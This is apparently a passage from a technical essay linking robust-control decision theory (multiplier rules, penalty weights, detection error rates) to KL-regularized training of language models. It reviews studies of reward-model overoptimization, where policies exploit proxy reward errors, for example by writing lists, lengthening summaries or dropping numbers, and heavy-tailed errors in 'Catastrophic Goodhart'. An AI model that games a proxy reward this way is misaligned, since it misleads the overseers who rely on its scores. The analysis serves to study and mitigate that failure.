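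With reading 1 as the reward, β = 6, and a reference policy that is bold 10% of the time, the added reward is −13.8 for the bold action and −0.6 for the cautious one. The cautious action's advantage of 13.2 outweighs the bold action's advantage of 6 under reading 1, so the agent is bold about 23% of the time. With an even reference policy, the added rewards were equal and the agent was bold 73% of the time. An action that π0 never takes has an added reward of minus infinity, so the agent never takes it either, however high its reward. The support of π0 restricts the agent's actions just as the support of q restricts Nature's weights.

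*Direct preference optimization*, a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, involves the same commitment. Chi and colleagues show that it treats β log(π/π0) as the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The comparisons determine how much the policy's odds should change from their starting values under π0. If the learned difference between two answers is 2 and β = 1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. An answer that starts at a probability of 50% then rises to 88%, but one that starts at 1% rises to only 7%.

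The added reward is only as good as π0, which may be a poor guide in new situations. Suppose π0 imitates people in training situations where the two readings agreed and the bold action was always right. In a new situation where the readings disagree, π0 still gives the bold action a probability of 0.95. Suppose also that reading 2 is correct and the agent trains on exactly that reward. That reward is 14 higher for the cautious action, but at β = 6 the added reward is 17.7 higher for the bold one. The agent takes the bold action about 65% of the time and earns −5.1 on average. With β = 2, it would take the bold action less than 2% of the time.

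A higher β is therefore less safe here, even though the agent has the right reward. The reference policy's confidence causes the damage. If π0 were evenly split in situations outside its training data, the agent would be bold only 9% of the time at β = 6. How imitation-trained reference policies behave in such situations is an empirical question.

An agent that combines the KL penalty with a multiplier rule over candidate rewards still treats the reward implied by π0 as certain, even if it doubts every candidate. The joint objective adds the same β log π0 under every candidate, so Nature cannot reduce that term by shifting weight among them.

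### A set of references

If no single reference deserves so much trust, the agent can use several. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, replace the single baseline with a set of "structured" models, each with a substantive motivation and few parameters. The decision maker does not know which to use and suspects that all of them are wrong, so she also considers "unstructured" models, included only because they are statistically close to a structured one. The baseline now only helps describe the other members of the structured set.

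Hansen later gave the approach an axiomatic foundation with Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci, in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. With relative entropy as the distance and Q as the set of structured models, their criterion is

V(u) = min over p of { E_p[u] + θ × min over q in Q of KL(p||q) }.

This is the multiplier rule with several references from the table of variational costs. Since both operations are minimizations, their order does not matter, and the same value comes from two stages:

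V(u) = min over q in Q of { min over p of { E_p[u] + θ KL(p||q) } } = min over q in Q of { −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)] }.

The inner stage guards against errors in one structured model, and the outer stage picks the structured model that is worst for the policy. If Q contains only one model, this is the ordinary multiplier rule. When θ is infinite, Nature cannot leave Q, and the criterion becomes the maxmin rule, which scores a policy by the minimum of E_q[u] over Q. The paper calls such an agent neutral towards misspecification, because it is cautious about which structured model to use but behaves as though one of them were right.

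Suppose three sources of evidence support weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on reading 2, and the designer has no good reason to prefer one. The table gives the value of the bold policy under each weight. The criterion takes the lowest value in each row.

| θ | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 8.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| 50 | 7.60 | 5.31 | 3.12 |
| 20 | 6.83 | 4.09 | 1.69 |
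| 10 | 5.06 | 1.77 | −0.70 |

At θ = 20, the bold policy's value exceeds the cautious policy's 4 under the first two references but not under the third. The paper's axioms distinguish what the agent can justify from what it chooses. It can justify a preference only if that preference holds under all the structured models, so here it cannot justify either policy over the other. It still has to choose, and an axiom called caution requires it to take the certain option unless it can justify preferring the uncertain one. This axiom produces the outer minimum. Without it, the agent could combine the three values another way, such as by averaging them.

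The agent in this example is cautious only because Q includes the weight 0.3. Hansen and Sargent, like Sims, recommend checking whether the worst-case beliefs are plausible, a test that the statistician Irving Good proposed in 1952. A designer who finds 0.3 implausible should remove it from Q, and the agent would then be bold at θ = 20. The test applies to the structured models, which someone put forward as credible. Nobody made that claim for nature's further distortions, which θ limits instead.

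### Several candidate rewards, each in doubt

Making each candidate reward a structured model in its own right reduces the criterion to the maxmin rule over the candidates, and θ has no effect. In the two-reading example, Q would then contain one distribution that is certain of reading 1 and another that is certain of reading 2. Every other distribution over the two readings is infinitely far from both, so Nature can only choose one reading or the other, and the bold policy is worth −10 at every θ.

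θ matters only if each candidate allows for some variation of its own. Suppose that under each reading, the bold policy's true return is normally distributed around the stated figure with a standard deviation of 4, while the cautious policy's return is exact. Let κ be the penalty per unit of relative entropy for distorting a reading's own distribution. By the earlier calculation for normal rewards, this variation lowers the bold policy's value under each reading by 16/(2κ). At κ = 20, its values are 9.6 and −10.4, and the set criterion with penalty κ uses the lower value, −10.4.

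To use the weights q as well, the agent can apply a second multiplier rule to these two values, with θ as the price of changing the weights. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* studies this combination and its limits. The bold policy's values are:

| Price θ of changing the weights | Readings exact (κ infinite) | Readings in doubt (κ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 6.00 | 5.60 |
| 20 | 4.09 | 3.69 |
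| Close to 0 | −10.00 | −10.40 |

The top left figure is the expected reward, and the bottom right figure is the value under the set criterion. At θ = 20, doubt about the readings themselves is enough to make the agent cautious, because 3.69 is below 4.

Once the agent accepts that every candidate may be wrong, the weight of 0.8 can no longer be the probability that reading 1 is right. The paper suggests treating it as the probability that reading 1 is the best approximation to the truth among the candidates. If there are no ties, exactly one candidate is the best approximation, so the probabilities can still sum to 1.

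A set of references eases the support problem only to the extent that its members differ. Nature can use any candidate reward that at least one reference gives weight, but no others.

Using a set of references does not settle the choice of zeros and units. The theory assumes one utility function for all states, and the paper leaves utilities that depend on unknown parameters to an extended analysis. At θ = 10, adding 20 to reading 2 still makes an agent with the three references choose the bold policy, which it values at 10, over the cautious one, which it values at about 4.9. The shift also changes the worst-case reference, which for the cautious policy is now the one that gives reading 2 a weight of only 0.1.

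## What sets the penalty weight

Both θ and β are in units of reward, so their meaning depends on the reward scale. Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by 10 but leaves θ at 50. Each reading still ranks the policies as before, but the bold policy's value falls from 5.31 to about −23, while the cautious policy's rises from 4 to 40. The agent therefore switches from the bold policy to the cautious one, even though only the reward scale has changed.

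The penalty weight also depends on the unit of relative entropy. Natural logarithms measure it in nats and base-2 logarithms in bits, and a weight of 20 per nat equals about 13.9 per bit. For language models, a developer must also decide whether to sum or average the divergence over a response's tokens (the word fragments that the model produces one at a time). If a 500-token response diverges from the reference policy by 10 nats in total, the average is 0.02 nats per token. A β meant for the total is then 500 times too weak if the training program applies it to the average.

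Automatic reward rescaling can change the effective penalty weight without anyone noticing. Under an even reference policy, rewards of 10 and 4 have a standard deviation of 3. If the training program divides the rewards by 3, their difference shrinks from 6 to 2, and at β = 6 the agent is bold 58% of the time instead of 73%. The standard deviation also changes with the policy, so the effective penalty weight in the original reward units drifts during training even if β stays at 6.

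### A budget for Nature

One way to avoid the problem of units is to set a budget for how far Nature may move and let that determine θ. Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, cap the discounted size of the errors that a saver fears in her model of income, and interpret θ as the Lagrange multiplier on this cap. The budget is a pure number, so it stays the same if the designer multiplies all rewards by 10. For the bold policy, the budget of 0.109 that matched a θ of 20 would then imply a θ of 200.

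Few designers have an opinion about relative entropy, but a designer may be able to name the largest probability of reading 2 that she finds credible. She could then solve for the θ at which Nature would choose that probability against the bold policy. That policy's returns under the two readings differ by 20, so θ is 20 divided by the logarithm of the factor by which Nature raises the odds of reading 2.

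| Largest credible weight on reading 2 | Relative entropy from q | θ | Value of the bold policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.028 | 37.1 | 5.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.105 | 20.4 | 4.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 14.4 | 3.22 |

The agent is bold if the credible limit is below about 0.41 and cautious if it is higher. But the calculation depends on the policy. For a policy with twice the stakes, a limit of 0.4 implies a θ of about 41, so a single θ cannot hold Nature to the same credible limit for every policy.

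### Models that the data could not rule out

Economists usually choose θ so that the worst-case model would be hard to tell from the reference with the data at hand. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, measure this by the detection error probability, the average rate at which a likelihood test picks the wrong one of two models. Hansen and colleagues compute it by simulation:

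1. Choose a trial value of θ, solve the decision problem and find Nature's worst-case model.
2. Simulate many data sets from the reference model, each as long as the real record, and count how often the worst-case model has the higher likelihood.
3. Simulate data sets from the worst-case model and count how often the reference model has the higher likelihood.
4. Average the two error rates.
5. Repeat with other values of θ until the average equals the chosen rate.

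When θ is infinite, the two models are identical and the error rate is 50%. Lowering θ moves the worst-case model further from the reference model and reduces the error rate.

The calculation needs no simulation for the earlier plan that gains s for each unit of a standard normal shock, where Nature moves the mean to −s/θ. With N independent observations, the test picks the wrong model when the sample average falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two means. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√N, so the error rate is

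Φ( −s√N / (2θ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 5 and 100 observations, an error rate of 10% requires s√N/(2θ) to be 1.28, which gives a θ of 19.5. Nature then moves the mean by 0.26, and the plan's score falls by 0.64. The next table gives θ for other choices.

| Chosen error rate | θ with 100 observations | θ with 400 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29.7 | 59.4 |
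| 10% | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| 5% | 15.2 | 30.4 |

Quadrupling the data doubles θ and halves the adjustment to the plan's score. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies s by 10, and θ rises with it, so the method adjusts automatically to the units of the rewards.

The theory doesn't specify which error rate to use. The calculations for Tallarini's consumer, which QuantEcon repeats, used 5% and 10%. Anderson and colleagues report error rates for a range of shifts in the mean of the shocks, given a record of 200 quarters. The error rate is 19.8% for a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, 7.9% for 0.2, and 0.2% for 0.4. They regard shifts somewhat below 0.2 as hard to detect. In their models, the size of the shift is also the extra return per unit of volatility that investors demand because of their doubts. Doubts that the data don't rule out could therefore account for a substantial part of the historical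 value of 0.25, but not all of it.

For more complicated models, exact error rates are hard to compute, and Anderson and colleagues use an upper bound due to Herman Chernoff. Let L be the likelihood of the data under the worst-case model divided by their likelihood under the reference. The average error rate is half the expected value of min(L, 1) under the reference model. Since min(L, 1) is never more than L^α for any α between 0 and 1, the error rate is at most ½E[L^α]. For the normal shock, with h as the shift in the mean, this bound is

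½ exp( −N α(1 − α) h²/2 ).

The bound is tightest at α = ½, where it declines at a rate of h²/8 per observation. This rate, the Chernoff entropy, is here a quarter of the relative entropy, h²/2.

The bound is loose. In the example with 100 observations and a true error rate of 10%, the bound is 22%. A designer who set the bound itself to 10% would get a θ of 13.9, at which the true rate is about 3.6%, and would make the agent more pessimistic than intended. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are weak but find that they follow the same pattern as the true rates. Hansen and Sargent (2019), in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, apply both kinds of entropy to an investor who has a set of structured models of economic growth. They use these entropies to check whether the worst-case models are plausible and to set the penalty for moving away from the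 set.

A fixed error rate implies a different θ in each environment. Anderson and colleagues compare two economies, one in which consumption growth has a slow-moving component and one in which it doesn't. At the same θ, the worst-case model is easier to detect in the first. Someone who thinks θ measures doubt should therefore use a higher θ in that economy. Someone who thinks it measures risk aversion should use the same θ in both, because risk aversion is a trait of the person. The two interpretations fit the same choices within one economy but lead to different predictions when the economy changes.

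Hansen and colleagues find a similar difference between two versions of their saver's problem. At a θ of about 13,300 and one setting of her preferences, the error rate is 26% if she observes two components of her income separately, but 15% if she sees only the total. They doubt the two rates are fully comparable, because the saver who sees only the total has more kinds of error to worry about. A statistician who had to search through all of them would find detection harder than a test between two models suggests.

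The test is artificial in other ways, as Anderson and colleagues admit. It gives the two models equal prior probability, treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and requires a choice between the models after a fixed amount of data. The decision maker in their theory also never uses new data to improve her model. They justify this by arguing that she discounts the future and that the data would take too long to distinguish the models.

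### Asking the decision maker

If θ is part of a person's preferences, her choices should reveal it, for example through the premium she pays to avoid unknown odds in Ellsberg's urns. A designer could reveal hers by answering a similar question about the agent's task. Suppose she is neutral about chance, so she values a gamble that earns 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise at 6, its average. If she accepts the same odds for the bold policy but is indifferent between it and a certain 5, the difference of 1 comes from doubt about the reward and implies a θ of about 36.

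A second question tests whether one θ fits her. If all the stakes double, the same θ makes the bold policy worth about 7.6, so she should accept a certain 8 instead. If she refuses anything below 10, her caution scales with the stakes, as it does under the maxmin rule, and no single θ describes it.

This method needs no data about the reward, but the designer must be able to judge stakes in units of reward, and the agent will be as cautious as she is. Economists use hypothetical gambles to judge whether a level of risk aversion is reasonable, and Anderson and colleagues propose using detection probabilities to do the same for a level of doubt.

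### Doubt that responds to experience

Hansen and Sargent's decision maker keeps the same θ however well her model predicts. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets it change. His agent has a set of structured models of what each action leads to, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It scores an action by applying the multiplier rule within each model and averaging the results with those probabilities. It also keeps track of how badly the models fit. Let LLR be the log-likelihood ratio between the best-fitting distribution in a much broader set and the best-fitting of the agent's own models. After t periods, the agent sets

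1/θ = LLR / (c t),

where c is a positive constant. If one of the models is right, the average ratio LLR/t falls towards zero, θ grows without limit and the agent ends up maximizing expected utility. If every model is wrong, the average ratio settles at the relative entropy of the truth from the closest model, and some doubt remains for good.

Lanzani uses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to illustrate the danger of having no such doubt. The agent can bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1, or stay out for 0. It considers two models, one in which the probability of heads is 0.9 and one in which it is 0.4. The second fits better, so a Bayesian agent comes to believe it, bets on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per toss forever.

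The relative entropy of the true coin from the 0.4 model is about 0.081, so under Lanzani's rule θ approaches c/0.081. Betting on tails is worth less than staying out when θ is below about 2.47, so the agent stops losing money if c is below about 0.2. The long-run outcome also depends on how fast the agent's doubt responds to poor fit. Lanzani proves that if a misspecified agent's behaviour settles down, it must take one of three forms.

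| Response to poor fit | Example of a rule for 1/θ | Long-run behaviour | The coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | LLR/t² | Expected utility under the closest model | Bets on tails |
| Proportional to the average misfit | LLR/(ct) | Robust control around the closest model | Stays out if c < 0.2 |
| Demanding | LLR/√t | Maxmin over everything the models allow | Stays out |

He defends the proportional rule by arguing that it can satisfy two requirements at once. The agent's average payoff should not fall much below what it could guarantee itself, and it should be close to the best possible when one of the models is nearly right. Some c satisfies both requirements if the same model fits best whatever the agent does and what the models imply about one action determines what they imply about the others. In some decision problems, no rule that is always more lenient or always more demanding than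 the proportional one can satisfy both.

The constant c has the same problem of units, because LLR is a pure number and c is therefore in units of reward. If each bet on the coin wins or loses 10, c has to be below 2 instead of 0.2. Lanzani notes that no single value of c works for every decision problem, and argues that none should, because how much an error in a model matters depends on what the model is for.

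Behaviour may never settle. A central bank that keeps to a conservative policy may find that its models explain the results well, so its doubts fade and it tries a more aggressive policy. The models then fail, and the bank returns to the conservative one. Lanzani uses such cycles to explain the record of monetary policy. He also cites a study of taxpayers in which about 40% held beliefs that matched a simplified, linear tax schedule, but 20% fewer acted on them. Distrust of the simplified model would produce this gap, but other causes could too.

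Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, add a taste for simplicity. Nature's penalty now includes a term for how spread out its chosen distribution is, so the value of an action under a single model q is

min over p of { E_p[u] + θ KL(p||q) + μ H(p) },

where H(p) is the entropy of p and a positive μ makes concentrated worst cases cheaper for Nature. If μ is below θ, the worst case is proportional to q(i)^(θ/(θ−μ)) exp(−u(i)/(θ−μ)). A strong enough taste for simplicity ends the cycles between a safe and a risky action, and behaviour settles on one of them. Fudenberg and Mudekereza argue that it tends to be the safe one. In their example, the safe action pays the same after a good or a bad outcome, each equally likely, so any worst case for it stays spread out and the entropy term raises its score. The worst case for the risky action can concentrate on the bad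 outcome.

In the two-reading example, by contrast, a taste for simplicity favors the bold policy. At θ = 20 and μ = 5, the bold policy scores 7.44 and the cautious one 6.27, so the bold policy's lead grows from 0.09 to 1.17. Moving weight to the less likely reading makes the distribution more even, and the entropy term then adds more to the bold policy's score. The cautious policy also scores above its certain reward of 4. Whether a taste for simplicity makes an agent cautious therefore depends on the reference weights.

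Mudekereza (2026), in *Motivating Innovation with Misspecified Contracts*, shows that good news can raise doubt too. A firm gives a researcher a set of models of how a project might turn out, and the researcher uses Lanzani's criterion. An early success normally makes the project look better, but a success that none of the models explains also lowers the researcher's trust in all of them. This loss of trust can be so great that no contract would persuade the researcher to continue. An agent that learned its reward from human ratings could react similarly to ratings far above anything its reward models predicted, because a pleasant surprise can fit the models as poorly as an unpleasant one.

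### Targets and schedules for β

A developer can also set the policy penalty from a budget, by choosing a target for KL(π||π0) and adjusting β until the trained policy meets it. β is then the Lagrange multiplier on the policy's divergence. With an even reference policy and reading 1 as the reward, a target of 0.11 nats corresponds to a β of 6. If all rewards are ten times as large, the same target corresponds to a β of 60 and the policy is unchanged.

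A controller can do this during training by measuring the divergence after each batch, then raising β if the divergence is above the target and lowering β if it is below. In the example, the divergence at β = 3 would settle at 0.33, three times the target, so the controller would keep raising β until it reached 6. No policy in this example can reach a target above log 2 (about 0.69), so with such a target the controller lowers β towards zero.

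A schedule instead changes β at set times, regardless of the divergence. If training fully optimizes the objective at the end, only the last β affects the result, and the earlier values affect only the path of learning. Replacing the reference policy partway through has a more lasting effect. If the developer trains to the optimum k times and makes each trained policy the next reference, the final policy is proportional to π0(a) exp(k r(a)/β). Three rounds at β = 6 therefore produce the same policy as one round at β = 2, and the agent is bold 95% of the time.

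A target limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't indicate whether the reward is right. If the developer ties θ to β, as Hahami and colleagues do, the controller also changes the agent's caution about the reward whenever it adjusts β.

Tuning bases the choice of β on evidence. The developer trains policies at several values of β, asks people to judge how each policy behaves on tasks kept out of training, and keeps the β whose policy they judge best. How much this helps depends on which tasks people judge.

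### Data that bear on the reward

Methods that set θ from data need observations that the candidate rewards predict differently. If the candidates fit the training data equally well, those data have the same likelihood under every set of weights. A test between q and Nature's weights then has a 50% error rate at every θ, however many observations there are, so a designer who wants a 10% error rate cannot find a θ that produces it. Since the data cannot detect any of Nature's distortions, they also give no reason to keep θ from falling to zero, where the multiplier rule becomes the maxmin rule.

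Lanzani's rule gives the opposite result. If each reading is one of the agent's models and both fit the training data perfectly, the log-likelihood ratio is zero and θ is infinite. The agent averages over the readings, values the bold policy at 6 and chooses it. Detection errors depend on whether the data can separate q from other weights, while Lanzani's ratio depends only on how well the best candidate fits. His guarantees require a single best-fitting model, so they do not cover this case, which has two.

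Feedback from situations in which the readings disagree helps the agent learn which one is right, but it helps much less in judging whether 0.8 and 0.2 were the right weights to begin with. Only one reading is true, so even knowing it for certain amounts to a single draw from q. The table gives the error rate of a test between q and Nature's weights for someone who knows the true reading.

| θ | Nature's weight on reading 2 | Average error rate |
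|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 46% |
| 20 | 0.40 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.93 | 13% |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 10% |

The error rate never falls below 10%, so a designer who thinks every model with an error rate of at least 10% is worth guarding against would have to accept any θ, however low. The table also assumes knowledge the agent lacks when it must choose.

Detection works better when a reward model makes many separate errors. Suppose its errors on individual responses have a standard deviation of 5, and people have scored 100 responses that were not in the training data. The designer wants to know how far the average error could be from zero without being detected from those scores. The normal case applies again, and a detection error rate of 10% gives a θ of 19.5, which lowers the effective reward of each response by 0.64. This result applies only to responses like the 100 that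 people scored.

Tuning β has the same limitation. Suppose the agent trains on reading 1 with an even reference policy, and on most of the judged tasks the bold action earns 10 and the cautious one 4 under both readings. On the remaining share f of the tasks the readings disagree, and reading 2 is right. An agent that is bold with probability a then earns an average of

4 + (6 − 20f) a.

When f is below 0.3, the average rises with a, and the judgments favour the lowest available β. If that is β = 1, the agent earns about −10 wherever the readings disagree, compared with −6.2 at β = 6.

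## Whether the penalty protects against a wrong reward

The guarantee for KL-regularized policies covers only the reward changes that Nature may make, so its practical value depends on whether real errors resemble those changes. Checking this requires a measure of true quality. Human judgments are expensive, so most experiments use a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and the experimenters train a smaller proxy model on those labels. They then optimize a policy against the proxy and track its gold score. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, they call the result overoptimization.

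### Early experiments on overoptimization

The first experiments, from 2022 and 2023, are now dated because their models were far smaller than current ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion, and a policy with 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the proxies trained on 90,000 of them.

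They optimized each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the original policy. The other method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants that depend on the proxy, the gold score followed

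- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

Under these formulas, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls. It returns to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

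Gao and colleagues did most of their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty's weight. A penalized policy stopped moving at a lower KL divergence, but its gold score there was about the same as an unpenalized policy's at that divergence. Its proxy score was higher, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to early stopping, and warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, so even the unpenalized runs had some restraint.

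In this experiment, the penalty limited the damage by keeping the policy close to where it started, but it did not lead to better responses at a given distance from there. This fits the formula for the best regularized policy, which raises the odds of high-scoring responses in the same way whether their scores are right or wrong. A developer still needs the gold score or human judgments to know where to stop.

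*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. The paper measures quality by win rates, as judged by the language model GPT-4. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not stop win rates from declining.

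### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble gives Nature several candidate rewards to choose from. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model 7 billion. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement among human annotators.

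With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the average, the minimum and the variance penalty all raised the final gold score above that of a single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the average did when the labels were noisy.

Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single proxy, the weight had to be 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. Caution about the reward therefore did not replace the penalty on the policy, but it allowed that penalty to be much weaker.

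The variance weight that worked best in best-of-n sampling was 0.5, which corresponds to θ = 1. Setting θ equal to the KL weight, β = 0.01, would have made the variance weight 50. The best value may differ between best-of-n and PPO, but a hundredfold difference is a reason to tune θ and β separately.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues obtained less favourable results with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source. They judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same data and a separate language model, PaLM-2-Large, that was not trained on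 those data.

The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On the Reddit task, the largest models' accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about responses that optimization had selected. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time. As with the two readings, both candidates fit the training data and the difference appears later.

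Comparison data determine a reward model's scores only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training objective that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. They point out that without this term, a minimum or median across models would be meaningless.

The table gives results for the largest reward models on the Reddit task, with best-of-n sampling and averaged scores. A win means the larger reward model scored the selected response higher than one from the original policy.

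| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The average usually did as well as any other rule, and the minimum did worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better with smaller models on this task. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum underperforms when an ensemble is small or its members are correlated, because it uses only the lowest score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) nevertheless prefers the minimum for an ensemble whose members share one encoder and differ only in a final layer.

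### Errors that every model shares

Reinforcement learning exposed a limit of all these rules. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. Policies trained on the ensemble, or on any of three of its members, responded with lists about half the time. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less likely to contain errors but also less informative.

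Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. If five models overrate a response by the same amount, the average, the minimum and the multiplier rule all overrate it by that amount at every θ, because Nature has no more accurate model to shift weight to. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

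The KL penalty does little against such habits either, because they are already common in the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy writes lists 8% of the time. Raising this to 50% requires a divergence of only 0.61 nats, and the optimal regularized policy makes this change if the reward overrates lists by about 2.4β.

Later work has mainly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need or to make their members more varied. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticizes the use of several full reward models for the memory and computing time it takes, and looks for an uncertainty estimate that a developer can add to one existing model. *UMM-RM* (2025), which studies reward models built from several expert networks, reviews other attempts, including averaging the models' parameters instead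 of their scores. An ensemble that needs less memory and computing time makes the penalty easier to use, but it helps with shared errors only if its members really differ.

### How much optimization the data support

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a policy should move from the reference model when its reward model has been trained on a limited number of comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter reference model, then selected among them by best-of-n or reweighted them with the exact formula for the best KL-regularized policy.

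In their theory, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a policy with KL budget K can gain at most

σ √(2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) }),

where p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to the new prompt. The first term is the familiar limit for normal rewards. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. Even a policy that could pick the best of those responses would gain only what the highest of that many normal draws allows.

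Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit only slightly. With p = 1, the limit is about 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Doubling the data justifies only about 0.69 nats of extra divergence.

The measured peaks fitted this pattern. For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n selection, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold gain, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy, the difference between √(log M) and log M was statistically significant.

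This gives a developer a reason to tie the policy's KL budget to the amount of preference data. But the theory only bounds how much a policy can gain, and does not explain why its true reward may fall. Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy equal to the average true reward given the comparisons. A policy's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so optimizing the proxy harder cannot lower its expected true reward. Real proxies lack this property, and the experiments used the gold model to locate the peak. The experiments also reweighted a fixed set of responses instead of training a policy, which could have exposed new kinds of error.

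### Heavy-tailed errors

A small KL divergence can also allow a very large error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and study the case where the error has a heavy tail under the reference policy. A tail is heavy if the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t.

The argument relies on making a rare response with a very large error slightly more likely. Suppose such a response has an error of x and a true reward equal to the reference policy's average. A new policy gives this response with probability 10/x and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its average proxy reward rises by about 10, and its average true reward does not change. Its divergence from the reference depends on how rare the response was under the reference.

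| Error x | How often the new policy gives the response | KL if the reference probability is 1/x³ | KL if the reference probability is exp(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the divergence goes to zero while the proxy gain stays at 10. The gain could equally have been 1,000, so the KL-regularized objective has no upper limit at any β. In the light-tailed case, a gain of 10 always requires a divergence of close to 10 nats, so a penalty with a weight above about 1 outweighs the gain.

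The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, with an uncertain effect on true reward. They worry more about what happens if a developer caps the KL divergence, because a policy could then keep its score high by making rare errors more extreme while its ordinary responses get worse.

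Light tails remove this danger, and if the error is also independent of the true reward, optimizing the proxy raises the true reward. The regularized policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), which splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. With independence, the first factor raises the average true reward regardless of the error. For example, suppose the true reward and the error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.5. The average proxy reward then rises by 4 and the average true reward by 2, at a divergence of 4 nats. Half of the proxy's gain is error, but lowering β still raises the true reward.

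The error must be independent of the true reward here, and it is not enough for it to average zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A proxy score above 6 is then about a million times as likely to come from this middle band as from a response whose true reward is above 6. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore cannot push the average true reward above 1. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of this average at 0, but it is 1 because selection favours the upper end of the band.

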